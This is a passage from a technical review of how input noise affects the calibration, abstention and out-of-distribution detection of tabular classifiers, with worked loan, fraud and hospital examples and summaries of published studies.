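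Column drop results are also imprecise when there are too few repetitions. On HELOC, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 for random drop, because each repetition drops different columns. On Childhood Lead, which has seven columns, about 21% of repetitions would drop none. The suite has only one level per corruption and no calibration scores on corrupted rows, so it can't be used to test whether confidence follows accuracy as noise increases.

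### Noise and language models as judges

In March 2026, Khomiakov and Frellsen proposed a test that uses a series of noise levels to help decide whether to trust a large language model as a "judge" that labels data in place of people. They reasoned that a model that uses its inputs properly should perform worse as those inputs become noisier.

One study tested GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on public classification datasets. Each prompt described the task and gave 20 labelled examples, with at most ten numerical columns per row. The study added noise only to numerical columns, using both independent noise with covariance s²D² and covariance-matched noise with covariance s²DRD. Here D = diag(σ_1, …, σ_d) contains the columns' standard deviations, R is their correlation matrix, and s scales the noise. Severity was defined as 40 minus the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, so severity zero still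 has a little noise (s = 0.01). The study reports neither the number of severity levels nor the highest one.

At each level they ran the model five times, then fitted a straight line to accuracy against severity and tested whether its slope was below zero, at a significance level of 5%. Accuracy fell significantly on 49 of 138 datasets: 32 under both kinds of noise, 11 only under covariance-matched noise and 6 only under independent noise. If noise had no effect anywhere and the two tests on each dataset were independent, about 13 datasets would show a significant fall in at least one test by chance, but fewer than one would in both. The 32 datasets where accuracy fell under both kinds of noise are therefore much firmer evidence than the other 17.

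The other 89 datasets, where the curve was flat, are harder to interpret. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts there, such as memorised associations, and they treat a flat curve as a warning. In a follow-up on clean data from 124 of the datasets, median accuracy was 61.8% where the curve had been flat and 69.1% where it had fallen. This fits their interpretation, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so there may be no difference.

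A flat curve has several less worrying explanations:

- The model had little accuracy to lose. Only 1 of 17 datasets with more than 50 columns showed deterioration, against 23 of 48 with ten or fewer. With ten columns in the prompt, the model may have lacked the useful ones from the start.
- The noise missed the evidence. The 138 datasets include Mushroom and Tic-Tac-Toe, whose original columns are categorical, so the noise either left them alone or altered arbitrary codes.
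- The noise was too weak for a straight line to detect its effect. In the one-column numerical example, going from 40 to 10 decibels lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points, and going from 10 to 0 lowers it by another 7.
- The model coped well, because errors in different columns cancelled out.

The label "insensitive" also covers datasets where accuracy rose, because a one-sided test can't distinguish a rise from no effect. On ILPD, a dataset of liver patients, the slope was clearly positive under both kinds of noise.

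A tester can narrow these explanations down by first comparing clean accuracy with the frequency of the most common class, which shows whether the model did better than always guessing that class and so had accuracy to lose. Running a simple reference classifier on the same copies shows whether the noise removed usable evidence. The strongest check is to shuffle the noised columns completely. If accuracy still doesn't fall, the model wasn't gaining accuracy from those columns. If it does fall, the model uses them, and the original noise was too weak or the model tolerated it.

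Despite the word "calibration" in its title, the study measured GPT-5-mini's accuracy but not the probabilities the model stated. It therefore can't show whether the model was overconfident on noised rows, even on the datasets where its accuracy fell.

### Errors that spoil a run

- Fitting the noise scale on test data. If the tester estimates it separately for each hospital's test set, the hospital with the most varied patients gets the most noise. A comparison between hospitals then mixes the effect of the noise scale with the behaviour of the classifier.
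- Adding noise after encoding. Gaussian noise on a target-encoded employment column might turn 0.80 into 0.77, which corresponds to no employment status.
- Using a single seed. With one copy of 1,000 rows in the example above, the 95% interval for accuracy is about ±2.6 points, and nothing in the results shows how much of that comes from the noise draw.
- Choosing levels after seeing the results. If one classifier is better calibrated at s = 0.5 and another at s = 1, whoever picks the level also picks the winner. The grid should come from validation data or another dataset. *AdapTable* follows this principle for the settings of its method, which it tunes on a dataset that plays no part in the reported results. A tester who adds levels later should report the original ones too.

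## Measuring calibration on noised rows

After a run, the tester has each classifier's probabilities and the true label for every row at every noise level. Accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score and NLL each summarise part of these results, and any one of them can mislead on its own.

### Reading the scores together

Suppose 700 of 1,000 loan applicants repaid and 300 defaulted. On clean rows, a bank's classifier gives 600 applicants a 95% probability of repaying, and 540 of them repaid. It gives the other 400 a 25% probability, and 160 of them repaid. Adding noise to the rows moves 30 applicants who repaid from the first group to the second, and 30 who defaulted from the second to the first. A second classifier gives the same probabilities on clean rows, but on noised rows it gives every applicant 70%, the overall repayment rate.

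| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Defaults identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows, both classifiers | 78% | 87% | 0.09 | 0.1605 | 0.498 | 240 of 300 |
| Noised rows, first classifier | 72% | 87% | 0.15 | 0.2025 | 0.620 | 210 of 300 |
| Noised rows, second classifier | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0 of 300 |

Noise lowered the second classifier's ECE from 0.09 to a perfect 0, although the classifier no longer identifies any defaults. Its Brier score and NLL worsened because of this loss. A tester can confirm this kind of fallback by checking whether accuracy equals the frequency of the most common class and whether the probabilities no longer vary between rows.

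The Brier score and NLL rank the two classifiers differently on the noised rows. The first classifier gives 90 defaulters a 95% probability of repaying, and those 90 rows contribute 0.27 of its NLL of 0.620. The Brier score penalises these errors less, so the first classifier keeps its lead on that metric by still separating good applicants from bad ones. If a few confident errors would be very costly to the bank, NLL is the better guide.

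Real classifiers can produce much larger disagreements. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several ways of turning TabICL's internal representation of a row into class probabilities on 49 clean datasets. Comparing the row with one prototype per class gave an ECE of 0.463 and an NLL of 1.058. A vote among the nearest neighbours gave an ECE of 0.115 but an NLL of 2.840, probably because the vote can give the true class almost no probability. TabICL's normal output had an ECE of 0.042 and an NLL of 0.303. The accuracies of all three methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

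ECE uses absolute gaps, so it also hides the direction of the error. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. The sign matters under noise because a drop in accuracy can offset underconfidence and lower the ECE. In image experiments by Ferianc and colleagues, a network's error on TinyImageNet rose from 54% on clean images to 76% on corrupted ones, while its ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.101. Training with softened labels, which usually lowers confidence, increased the clean ECE to 0.295. These results suggest that the original network was underconfident on clean images and that corruption brought its accuracy closer to its confidence.

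The tester should plot the signed gap beside ECE at every noise level. If the two are equal in size, all the bins err in the same direction. If ECE is much larger, some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, and the tester needs to check each bin separately.

### What the Brier decomposition adds

A rise in the Brier score can come from lost information or from badly calibrated probabilities. For two classes, a standard decomposition separates them:

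Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Here o is the overall frequency of one class, such as repayment. In bin b, p_b is the probability given to that class and o_b is its observed frequency. Then

uncertainty = o(1 − o),

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N)(o_b − o)²,

reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N)(p_b − o_b)².

A high reliability term means poor calibration, despite its name. The formula is exact when all rows in a bin have the same predicted probability, and approximate otherwise.

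| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows, both classifiers | 0.2100 | 0.0600 | 0.0105 | 0.1605 |
| Noised rows, first classifier | 0.2100 | 0.0338 | 0.0263 | 0.2025 |
| Noised rows, second classifier | 0.2100 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |

The uncertainty term stays the same because noising doesn't change the labels. The first classifier's Brier score rises by 0.042, about 0.026 from lower resolution and 0.016 from worse reliability. Adjusting its probabilities could at best remove the reliability term. The second classifier gives every applicant the same probability, so there is nothing left to adjust.

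### Bins and sample size

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE above zero by chance. With ten bins of 100 rows each and an accuracy of around 80%, the expected ECE is about 0.03. With only ten rows per bin, it is about 0.10. Using more bins on the same test set also increases the expected ECE.

Noise that lowers accuracy can raise the measured ECE even if the classifier stays perfectly calibrated, because outcomes vary more at 60% accuracy than at 80%. With 100 rows per bin, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier rises from 0.032 to 0.039. To estimate this baseline, the tester can draw a new label for each row from the classifier's own probabilities and compute ECE against these labels. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECE values that a calibrated classifier would produce by chance. A measured ECE inside that range is no evidence of miscalibration.

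Pooling noised copies can cause a related mistake. If the tester computes ECE on ten pooled noised copies but only one clean copy, the noised figure contains less chance error, and noise may appear to improve calibration. Computing ECE on each noised copy and averaging the results avoids this.

Noise also moves rows between bins. As a frozen classifier's confidence rises, many rows may end up in the top bin, where overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel. Bins with equal numbers of rows spread them out, but their boundaries change with the noise level. Reporting ECE with both kinds of bins is a simple check. For this reason, *LWCal* (2026), which presents a recalibration method for tabular classifiers, reports adaptive ECE, the Brier score and NLL alongside ordinary ECE.

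### Rare classes

ECE weights each bin by its size, so it can stay low when calibration fails only on a rare class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. On clean rows, a classifier flags 80 payments with 85% confidence, and 68 of them are fraudulent. It labels the other 9,920 legitimate with 99.5% confidence. On noised rows, it again flags 80 payments with 85% confidence, but only 32 of them are fraudulent.

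The flags are now right 40% of the time instead of 85%, but ECE rises only from 0.002 to 0.005 because the flagged payments make up less than 1% of the rows. A gap of 45 points on those rows adds only 0.0036 to ECE.

The tester should therefore compute the signed gap separately for the rows predicted in each class, compare each class's average probability with its frequency, and report intervals for these figures. With 32 correct flags out of 80, the 95% interval for their accuracy is roughly 29% to 51%, which excludes 85%. With 3 correct out of 8, the interval is 9% to 76%, so the test set is too small to measure how much overconfidence noise causes in that class.

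### Borderline rows

A tester has the clean version of every noised row, so they can sort rows by clean confidence and follow the same rows as the noise grows. The table does this for rows with a clean value of 0, 0.5 or 1.5 in the earlier one-column example, where the frozen classifier is perfect on clean data.

| Clean confidence | Accuracy, s = 0.5 | Mean confidence, s = 0.5 | Accuracy, s = 1 | Mean confidence, s = 1 |
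|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 50% | 78% |
| 73% | 66% | 74% | 59% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 93% | 89% | 89% |

Nearly all the overconfidence comes from rows that started near the decision boundary. Noise can only push a row on the boundary away from it, in a random direction, so the classifier becomes more confident in what is still a guess. For rows that the classifier predicted with 95% confidence without noise, adding noise lowers confidence and accuracy by about the same amount.

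Accuracy alone would hide the damage to the borderline rows, because their predictions were no better than guesses even before noise was added. The groups would also be misleading if the classifier were already miscalibrated on clean data, so the tester should first check the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group on clean data. To compare several classifiers, the tester should group the rows by their clean confidence averaged across all the classifiers, because otherwise each classifier would have its own set of borderline rows.

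On real tables, the tester can group predictions by confidence, using ranges such as 50–60%, 60–75%, 75–90% and 90–100%. If the 90–100% group becomes strongly overconfident, the cause is probably not ordinary noise in borderline rows, and the tester should look for impossible values or combinations of values.

### Abstaining on uncertain rows

Many systems pass uncertain cases to a person, so a useful test is whether accuracy on noised rows recovers when the classifier abstains on those with the lowest confidence. The tester sorts the rows by confidence, removes the least confident ones in steps, and plots accuracy on the remaining rows against the fraction kept.

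The frozen classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated on noised rows, but they still rank the rows correctly by how likely each prediction is to be right. In the one-column example at s = 1, abstaining on the least confident 32% of noised rows raises accuracy on the rest from 76.0% to 84.1%, the accuracy on clean rows. Abstaining on half raises it to 88%.

However, a deployed system usually uses a fixed confidence threshold chosen on clean data. The next table shows the same example with a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%.

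| Noise s | Share of rows below 80% confidence | Accuracy on the remaining rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 93% |
| 1 | 30% | 84% |
| 2 | 22% | 71% |

The system abstains on fewer cases as its inputs get worse. A tester who plots only the sorted curve would conclude that abstention works well, so a test of a deployed system should include its actual threshold.

Conversely, probabilities that are correct on average may not rank cases usefully. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on classifiers that can abstain, Rabanser (2025) splits the gap between a real and an ideal accuracy curve into five sources of error and concludes that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. With two classes, for example, temperature scaling changes every confidence but not their order, so the accuracy curve stays the same. Scaling can still help a system with a fixed confidence threshold by moving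 more rows below the threshold.

### The noise test of Ferianc and colleagues

The 2023 study by Ferianc and colleagues has the most complete published calibration results for tabular data under artificial noise. They trained small neural networks on five classification datasets, with and without various kinds of training noise, and averaged each score over all the types and levels of noise they added to the test data. The table shows their results for Adult, an income dataset, in per cent. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, while "model noise" periodically shrinks the network's weights and adds small random amounts to them.

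| Training method | Error, clean | Error, noised | ECE, clean | ECE, noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 15.54 | 15.73 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| Dropout | 14.82 | 14.92 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Model noise | 14.72 | 14.81 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

Dropout reduced ECE on the noised rows by 71%, and model noise reduced it by 58%. But both methods had almost the same advantage on clean rows as on noised ones, so the results are evidence of better calibration in general, not of special resistance to noise.

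Ferianc and colleagues also ranked the training methods separately on clean and noised rows and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of methods and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Its average over the five datasets was 0.718 for error, 0.901 for ECE and 0.893 for NLL. The ECE rankings therefore disagreed on about 5% of pairs on average.

The noised test therefore added little when choosing between these training methods. This reflects the strength of the noise more than a general limit of noise tests. The scaling factors kept the noise so mild that a classifier which copies the label of the nearest training row stayed above 99% accuracy. On Adult, noise raised the ordinary network's ECE by only 0.38 points, which is too little to reorder many of the 15 methods, whose clean ECE ranged from 0.95 to 3.74. With even weaker noise, the correlation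 would have approached 1 regardless of the classifiers.

The lower figure for error also doesn't show that noise matters more for accuracy than for calibration. On the Abalone dataset, the clean errors of all 15 methods lay between 43.06% and 43.74%, so small random differences could change their order. Toxicity is also weak evidence, because its error rates are consistent with a test set of only 34 rows, and the ordinary network's error appeared to fall under noise, from 47% to 45%.

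In their image results, which used much stronger corruption, the correlation for error stayed high at 0.857, but for ECE it fell to 0.496 on average and to 0.118 on TinyImageNet. Clean ECE was therefore a poor guide to which image classifiers would be well calibrated on corrupted inputs. Strong noise on tables might have the same effect, and the 0.901 doesn't rule that out.

### The healthcare study

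Reza and Mostakim (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise on aleatoric uncertainty in healthcare data*, compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on two medical datasets, Heart Disease and Diabetes:

- Bayesian neural networks, which use a distribution over the network's weights instead of single values.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout switched on during prediction and averages many random runs.
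- Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks.
- Evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities.

Adding more Gaussian noise consistently raised estimated aleatoric uncertainty, and it worsened accuracy, NLL, ECE and the Brier score. Deep ensembles were more robust, and uncertainty changed more sharply with evidential learning.

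Uncertainty rose, as it should, but the rise in ECE means that it didn't match the loss of accuracy. Without the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, we can't tell whether uncertainty rose too little or too much, so the sharper response of evidential learning is not necessarily an advantage. Sample size may also affect the ECE. If the Heart Disease data are the common version with 303 patients, a test set of one fifth has about 60 rows, few enough that even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE above 0.1.

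Reza and Mostakim present noise as a way to protect privacy and regularise models, both of which normally involve training on noisy data. Their findings support including a deep ensemble in a noise test, but do not measure how much better it would do as a frozen classifier.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how input noise at prediction time affects the calibration of boosted trees or tabular foundation models, though several come close.

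The foundation models are well calibrated on clean data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, TabPFN had a mean ECE of 0.043 and TabICL had 0.042. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used TabPFN to classify images, text and audio that other models had turned into columns of numbers. TabPFN had the best average rank of nine classifiers on both ECE and NLL, ahead of XGBoost and two other boosted-tree methods. But that paper's noise test, like the one in *TabICLv2*, corrupts only the training labels.

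Studies that do alter the features tend not to measure calibration. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's predictive performance stayed high when the table contained irrelevant columns, correlated columns or wrong labels. *FlagGAM* added Gaussian noise to half of the numerical test entries and measured how well classifiers ranked positive cases above negative ones. The ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.036 for XGBoost and 0.023 for the paper's own method. This score depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a classifier could become overconfident without its score changing.

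*Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports TabPFN's ECE on data damaged by missing values, outliers or duplicate rows. It compares ways of cleaning the data, and the resulting ECE differs from that of standard preprocessing by at most 0.0042, on five datasets with one random seed. The paper calls this breakdown exploratory.

The way these models work suggests how they will behave on noised rows, though this needs testing. As Zhang and colleagues explain, TabPFN learns by minimising NLL over many synthetic datasets, which should give good probabilities when the rows to be predicted come from the same source as the context. In a noise test, the clean context contains no sign of the noise, so TabPFN will probably be overconfident in the same way as a conventional frozen classifier. Boosted trees are partly protected, because a value far outside the training range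 can't raise their confidence without limit.

### Recalibrating for noise

A tester may want to correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. In the one-column example, the correct temperature T is 1 + s², so a value fitted at one noise level, including on clean rows, is wrong at every other level. The table compares T = 1 with T = 2, the correct value at s = 1. A positive gap means overconfidence.

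| Noise s | Accuracy | Signed gap, T = 1 | Signed gap, T = 2 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 0 points | −11 points | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 81.4% | +3 points | −7 points | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 76.0% | +10 points | 0 points | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 67.3% | +22 points | +14 points | 1.09 | 0.71 |

Recalibrating at s = 1 fixes the probabilities there but makes the classifier 11 points underconfident on clean rows. At s = 2, the recalibrated classifier is still so overconfident that predicting 50% for every row would give a slightly better NLL (0.69). Accuracy is the same before and after recalibration.

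T = 2 raises the NLL on clean rows, so whether to use it depends on how common noise is in use. If some rows are clean and the rest have noise at s = 1, T = 2 gives a lower NLL than T = 1 only when at least 40% of the rows are noisy. A temperature between 1 and 2 would work better on a mixture than either value, but it would not be the best temperature for clean rows or for noisy ones. If the system records which inputs are unreliable, such as self-reported incomes, the developer can fit a separate temperature for those rows and leave the others unchanged.

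Isotonic regression and histogram binning can fit more complicated corrections than a single temperature, but Zhang and colleagues note that they often reduce accuracy while improving calibration. *LWCal*, which addresses wrong labels in the calibration data rather than noisy inputs, reports a trade-off between lower calibration error and stable proper scores. The tester should judge any correction by the Brier score and NLL as well as ECE.

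The correction must be fitted on noised copies of validation rows, not on the test set. A corrected classifier is also no longer frozen, so its scores should be reported alongside the original scores at every noise level, including zero.

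## Testing whether uncertainty identifies out-of-distribution rows

ECE, the Brier score and NLL are averages over all rows, so a few OOD rows, such as applicants with a negative income, barely affect them. A classifier can do well on all three and still predict a 99% chance that such an applicant will repay. To find out whether its uncertainty could have been used to flag these rows, the tester ignores the labels and checks whether noised rows get higher uncertainty scores than clean ones.

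### Procedure and metrics

1. Choose a score that is higher for more uncertain rows, such as 1 minus the confidence.
2. Find the threshold that 5% of clean validation rows exceed.
3. Apply the same score, with the same settings, to the clean test rows and to every noised copy.
4. At each noise level, compute the AUROC, treating every noised row as an OOD row, and the detection rate, which is the share of noised rows above the threshold.
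5. Repeat the comparison with a simple distance score, to see whether the noised rows were recognisable at all.

The settings must not depend on the batch of rows being scored. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *CCD* that converting a detector's scores to ranks within each test batch hides a shift that affects the whole batch. With a nearest-neighbour score, the gap in ranking between rows from new and familiar sources shrank from 14.1 points to 2.1 on the same rows.

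The table shows the procedure applied to the earlier one-column example, where the classes are centred on −1 and +1 and the frozen classifier is perfect on clean data. The distance score is the distance from 0, the midpoint between the classes.

| Noise s | AUROC, distance | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, distance | AUROC, 1 − confidence | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, 1 − confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
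| 0.5 | 0.51 | 7.1% | 0.49 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 12.7% | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 28.2% | 0.35 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 79.3% | 0.09 | 0.8% |

This classifier's uncertainty decreases with distance from the boundary, so it is most confident about the furthest rows. Stronger noise makes its uncertainty less likely to identify a row as out-of-distribution.

An AUROC near 0.5 is the right result for very mild noise. At s = 0.5, most noised values are still ordinary, so no score could do much better than the distance score in the table. A high AUROC at this level is suspicious because the detector may be picking up an artifact of the noise, such as a count of 2.3 loans.

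A near-perfect AUROC at extreme noise proves little, since a simple range check would also catch an income of 50 million. The same method can do much worse on harder cases. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row and reconstructs it, using the reconstruction error as the score. On two intensive-care datasets, it reached AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.998 when the OOD patients came from the other dataset, but only 0.50 and 0.57 when it was trained on patients over 70 and the OOD patients were younger. The most informative noise levels are therefore the intermediate ones, where the distance score's AUROC has started to rise but is still well below 1.

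AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed alarm uses only one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rows have noise at s = 10. At the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance score catches 79 of them and also flags 495 clean rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which presents the CALD monitor for tabular foundation models, also reports detection at 5% false alarms. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead report the false-alarm rate when a score catches 95% of OOD rows, often written FPR95. For the distance score at s = 10, that rate is 69%, so readers need to know which measure a paper reports.

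Rows that the noise leaves unaltered limit the AUROC. If each of ten categorical columns changes with probability 10%, about 35% of rows stay unaltered and score the same as clean rows, so even a perfect detector reaches only about 0.83. Computing the AUROC again on the altered rows alone removes this limit. For confidence intervals, the bootstrap should draw the clean and noised versions of a row together.

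### Choosing an uncertainty score

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the confidence, which is the maximum class probability. Entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, uses all the class probabilities. With two classes, both scores rank rows identically and have the same AUROC, so reporting both is redundant. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (50%, 50%, 0%) and (50%, 25%, 25%) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

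Neither score can distinguish a borderline row from an OOD row with the same probabilities. Ensemble disagreement can, at least in principle. The tester trains several classifiers on the same task and computes the mutual information,

I = H(average probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities).

If every member gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, I is 0, which is right for a borderline row. If half of them give 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but I is 0.49. The members may all extrapolate to an OOD row in the same way, in which case they agree and I is low.

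Distance and density scores, such as the distance to the nearest training rows, the Mahalanobis distance, and reconstruction error, measure how unusual a row is without using the classifier's prediction. They respond to any unfamiliar value, even one in a column unrelated to the label. They also give a low score to a borderline row in a crowded region, where the prediction is little better than a guess. They are therefore a useful baseline in the noise test but a poor replacement for confidence. An alarm based on such a score is a separate part of the system, so a good result with it doesn't show that the classifier's own uncertainty works.

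### Why confidence can rise far from the data

In a logistic regression with one column, a weight of 1 and no constant term, the log-odds equal the input. An input of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the log-odds to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, even if no training row was near 10. The model has learned which side of the boundary each class lies on, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With a temperature of 2, an input of 10 gives 99.3%, and an input of 20 gives 99.995% again.

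Neural networks with ReLU units behave similarly. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula. The number of patterns is finite, so a row that moves outwards in a straight line eventually stays within one pattern, and from there its log-odds are linear in the distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence then approaches 100% in almost every direction. The proof requires unbounded inputs and that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, which they consider a very weak condition. Image pixels have fixed limits, but incomes and laboratory values often have none, so the result applies more directly to tables. Clipping each column to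 its training range would stop the log-odds from growing without limit, but would also hide the strange value from the classifier.

Noise in a single field is more common in tables, and *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to this case. It shows that as the value in one column grows, maximum probability, entropy, the variance between ensemble members and mutual information all approach fixed values. This holds for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, as long as the column still affects every class's output in every member's outer region. The uncertainty can still be high at that point. If three of five networks assign repayment a probability near 1 and the other two assign it a probability near 0, the average is about 60% and the disagreement is large. But the uncertainty score stops responding to distance, and it settles near zero if all five networks assign the same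 class a probability near 1.

A decision tree doesn't extrapolate. If its highest split on income is at 250,000, two rows that differ only in income, one at 251,000 and the other at 25 million, reach the same leaf and get the same probability. Forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many such trees, so their output also stays constant beyond the last split. Whether an extreme row looks uncertain depends on the labels of the training rows in those outermost leaves. If the highest earners nearly always repaid, the confidence is high, and stronger noise in the income column moves more rows into the same confident leaf.

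Models that compare a row with the training data can do better. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, in which each training row's influence fades with distance, predict nearly equal class probabilities far from the training data. Wu and colleagues show that an idealised version of a tabular foundation model returns to the prior class probabilities instead. Suppose the prior probability of repayment is 70% and the prior has the same weight as one nearby applicant. With ten nearby applicants, nine of whom repaid, the predicted probability of repayment is (0.7 + 9)/(1 + 10), or 88%. If distance reduces each applicant's weight to 0.01, the prediction becomes (0.7 + 0.09)/(1 + 0.1), or 72%.

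A model that returns to the prior on out-of-distribution rows doesn't guarantee a high AUROC for detecting them. In a hospital where 13% of patients die, such a model predicts survival with 87% confidence for a patient it can't recognise. That may be a sensible probability, but it is higher than the model's confidence for many ordinary patients, so a score based on confidence would miss the row. The tester needs a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of the estimated probability.

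### Scaling one column in hospital data

Two studies from 2020 tested this behaviour on medical tables. The earlier one, *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020), used intensive-care records and a table of bank customers. It multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10 or 1,000 throughout the test set and repeated this for 30 columns. On average, ensembles became more certain when a column was rescaled. Only a variational autoencoder, trained to reconstruct ordinary rows, reliably detected the corruption.

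Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, then ran a larger test, in which models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data covered 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital (MIMIC-III) and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States (eICU). They computed six statistics over seven time windows for each of 14 clinical variables, giving 588 columns. They compared logistic regression, ordinary and recalibrated neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes-by-Backprop (a type of Bayesian neural network) and three kinds of ensemble. The baselines were an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a simple density model.

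They scaled one random column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, with 100 repetitions per factor, and used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separated the altered test set from the original. For most models, the AUROC fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew, when it should have risen, whichever uncertainty measure they used. These models were generally less uncertain about the altered records, so a doctor who relied on the scores would have trusted the corrupted records more than the correct ones.

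The autoencoder and PPCA did not show this fall, and neither did Bayes-by-Backprop or the anchored ensemble, which ties each network to a different random starting point to keep the members diverse. Bayes-by-Backprop scored only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU at ranking patients by risk of death, where 0.5 is chance and most of the other models scored about 0.85. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that underfitting explains why it did not show the fall. The anchored ensemble's result is more encouraging because it scored 0.84 and 0.83.

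The corruption in this test is cruder than most real faults. A thermometer that multiplied every reading by ten would change 28 of the 42 columns derived from temperature, because it would affect the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation in all seven windows. The test scales only one of them, which makes the row's values inconsistent with each other. This should make the corruption easier to detect, so it is more striking that most models fail.

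Ulmer and colleagues also left groups of patients out of training, defined by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, and used them as OOD rows. No model reliably detected any group except newborns, whose records differed significantly from the training data in 70% of columns. This time the autoencoder and PPCA failed too, although they stayed closer to chance where some classifiers fell well below it. In MIMIC-III, models trained without emergency patients ranked them by risk much less accurately than other patients, yet the models' uncertainty barely separated the two groups. A model that detects rows with scaled columns therefore may not detect groups of real patients whose individual values are plausible.

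In a separate test, they trained on one hospital dataset and treated the other as OOD. The density baselines were again best at detecting the OOD rows. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. Most classifiers predicted deaths about as well in the new dataset as in the one they were trained on. A row can be detectably different from the training data and still be easy to predict, so a high AUROC for OOD detection doesn't mean the flagged predictions are wrong.

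The main argument in defence of the confident classifiers is that a confident prediction on an unfamiliar row can be reasonable. Meijerink and colleagues give the example of a body temperature of 100 °C, which no patient has ever had. A model that has learned that risk rises with temperature reasonably predicts a very high risk. This argument holds when the extreme value exaggerates something true about the patient, but not when it is a typing error that carries no information. Confidence alone can't separate those cases, and a check on the plausible range of each field would stop both. Meijerink and colleagues also found that ensembles tended to be more uncertain about the patient groups on which their predictions were worse, which may matter more than spotting every unfamiliar group.

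### Results on synthetic data and newer models

The 2025 comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues uses two-dimensional synthetic data, for which they knew the correct probabilities. It covers an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble trained with a loss that encourages disagreement, evidential deep learning, Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model. Nearly all the training rows in the two main datasets lay within about 30 of the centre. The OOD rows lay at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000.

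On the out-of-distribution rows, most of the neural networks gave probabilities of almost 1 with an estimated uncertainty of about zero, even though they were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary rows. Increasing the training set from 250 rows to 10,000 didn't help. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty. The mixture model's probabilities started near 0.5 but moved towards 1 as the training set grew, which Grefsrud and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

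They also looked for settings that would make the networks more uncertain on OOD rows. Some did, but mostly in networks that had learned the task badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes helped without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets. In an extra test, both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Evidential deep learning could produce 50% on the OOD rows there, but it still assigned almost no uncertainty to that figure. A probability near 50% is therefore not enough to show that a method detects missing evidence.

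No published study appears to have repeated the column-scaling test on TabPFN or TabICL. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) benchmarks the uncertainty of four tabular foundation models on 112 datasets, but it uses class ranking, calibration and conformal measures. Azizmalayeri and colleagues cover an earlier generation, including FT-Transformer, a transformer trained separately on each table. When the OOD patients came from another dataset, some detectors based on ordinary network outputs fell below chance on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, but every detector stayed above chance with FT-Transformer. When the OOD patients came from the same dataset, younger patients were still almost impossible to detect with any model. Patients from care units missing from the training data were easier to detect. On MIMIC-IV, the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.79 for these patients, and detectors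 built on FT-Transformer were competitive with density models.

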